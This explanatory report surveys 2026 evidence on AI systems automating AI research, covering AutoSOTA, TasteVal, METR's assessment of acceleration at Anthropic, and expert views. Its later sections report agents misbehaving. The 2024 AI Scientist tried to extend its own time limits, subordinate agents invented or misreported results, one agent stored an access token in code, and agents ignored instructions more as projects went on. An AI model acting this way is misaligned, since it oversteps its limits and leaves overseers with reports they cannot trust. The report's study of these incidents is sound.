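Agents do better when someone has already set the goal. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that start from a published paper with public code, reproduce its main result and try to beat it. They succeeded with 105 papers, taking about five hours on each, and improved the results by almost 10% on average. One agent's job is to block false gains, such as those from leaked test data. Raising a published score is a narrower task than coming up with a new question, but it makes up a large part of machine-learning research, and other people can use the improved code.

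AI systems have also begun to train other models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that Sol's 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, doesn't mention it. The AI Scientist never did anything like this, but Sol was training a smaller model, not a more capable successor to itself.

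Agents are getting better at this kind of work. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that scores on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small language models, rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months.

### Choosing experiments more efficiently than experts

A laboratory can run only so many experiments, so choosing better ones has much the same effect as buying more computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems. The model being tested proposed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. The model being tested also had no access to test scores, whereas The AI Scientist had used its test scores to pick its winning experiments.

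Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, with the same coding model and up to 40 hours of processor time. The best attempt on each problem became the human baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = (processor time the expert needed to reach a score) / (processor time the model needed to reach the same score)

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which means it would need a little over 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the best human attempts, but by an uncertain margin. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

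The leading models are reaching a good answer much sooner: their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put the three-month trend into an existing forecasting model. The estimated chance that better research judgement alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and the higher estimate depends on the trend continuing. Doubling every three months means a 16-fold increase in a year, and the trend is based on less than a year of data. They also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research lacks.

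The test gave the models their problems, so it did not measure whether they could choose good ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with published human research in four areas of computing. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at finding the general directions people were working on than at turning them into the specific approaches people later used. But the benchmark uses published papers as the standard, so a good idea that nobody had pursued could count against an agent.

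### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

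The main measurement in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is an index that combines many benchmark scores. For Anthropic's models, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

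METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot check this guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company's account of how close it was to that threshold changed during the autumn. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a private version of the same document that the speed-up was plausibly already greater than that. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section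 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The policy covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic said it relied on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm that AI has already doubled the company's rate of progress.

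### How all these findings can be true

An AI system can fail at open-ended research while helping a laboratory move twice as fast, because the studies tested different kinds of work.

| Task | Who did the work | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question of an unpublished paper | Agents, almost alone | Grades from the original authors | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Invent a training method | Agents alone | Gain compared with a recent human method | 15% and 2% |
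| Choose experiments on a set problem | One model, with another writing the code | Processor time needed to match the best expert | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Improve Anthropic's models | Staff working with AI | Growth in benchmark scores | About twice the earlier rate |

Agents did worst when they had to invent something new or decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. They did much better on fixed problems with quick feedback. At Anthropic, people could give agents those problems and do the rest of the work themselves.

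Simple arithmetic shows how much this division of labour can achieve. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would only go twice as fast, because people would still take as long to do the other half. If AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project would go more than five times as fast. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for Anthropic, but they show that a laboratory can speed up a lot without an agent that can run a project by itself. METR (2026) had made a similar point in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking how much research could accelerate before full automation.

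The studies also used different models. Opus 4.8 ran the shadow evaluations, while the newer Opus 5.5 did well at choosing experiments. Opus 5.5 might do better on the same two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues plan more tests with newer models.

The AI Scientist carried out the whole research cycle but did most of it poorly. Anthropic seems to have gained speed by automating parts of the cycle well. Whether a system can produce a complete paper by itself is therefore a poor measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research.

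### Clune's communities of AI scientists

Jeff Clune told Scientific American that peer review would first have to deal with "a lot of slop and garbage," but that AI systems would eventually be far better at science than people. He foresees communities of AI agents building on their own discoveries. The unfinished papers submitted to ICLR 2027 fit his prediction about peer review.

The second part has some support too. On set problems, Opus 5.5 already chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts, and models are improving quickly at this. The forecast is weaker in claiming that AI communities could keep building on their own work, because errors accumulate. If a line of research depends on ten findings, each with an independent 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Human science has the same problem and relies on people repeating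 and criticizing each other's work to catch errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents can do this for each other. In the shadow evaluations, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case before the final draft. But in Epoch AI's test, an agent that relied on Sol's write-up would have built on a method that barely worked.

Clune's idea of a community of AI scientists may work sooner in mathematics, where software can check every step of a formal proof. Machine learning has no equivalent check for whether an experiment tested the right thing, so a community there would need much better reviewers than those that approved the workshop paper.

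### Liakata's case for people and agents

Maria Liakata, the language-processing researcher who found the system unoriginal, expects "advanced human-agent interaction" instead of fully autonomous discovery. She wants people to be able to examine the process and contribute to it.

This describes the successes of 2026 well. The speed-up at Anthropic came from staff working with AI, and the team behind The AI Scientist now recommends that people develop and verify its successor's best results. A supervisor could also have prevented some of the failures in the shadow evaluations. For instance, after the first five hours, a researcher could have told the agent studying personas to return to the ideas it had skipped.

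People may not always improve the results. The Vector Institute expects researchers to move from running experiments to directing them. But directing includes choosing the next experiment, and Opus 5.5 was already better than people at that on problems with quick feedback. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research with Claude. That share could still include the most important decisions, such as which problem to work on.

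None of these studies tested Liakata's view directly by comparing people working with AI against the same AI working alone. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that had no staff. Liakata is right about how AI research works best now, but the evidence cannot show how long that will last.

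### Safety in open-ended research

Lu and colleagues do not make the feedback argument in the main text of the Nature article, but they write that researchers need to do more to keep "open-ended exploratory AI" safe and in line with human values. They cite a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman on the tension between control and creativity in such systems. Open-ended systems are valuable because they can produce things their makers did not foresee, but this also makes it hard to write rules for everything they might do.

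The 2024 version of The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limits. In the shadow evaluations, one agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project's code. Both incidents were minor, but the agents in the evaluations also ignored more of their instructions as the projects went on, which would be a greater problem in longer or riskier work. The Vector Institute's post mentions a more serious danger, that such systems could create powerful but "unaligned" AI, which acts against what people want.

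Faster AI research could also leave safety research behind. Agents do best at work with clear scores, and much of safety research has none. Checking whether a model deceives people, for example, requires judgements about what it believes and intends. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, suggest that people may need to automate safety research if automated AI development outpaces it. They showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. With only 92 pairs, the model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so it may have done little better than chance.
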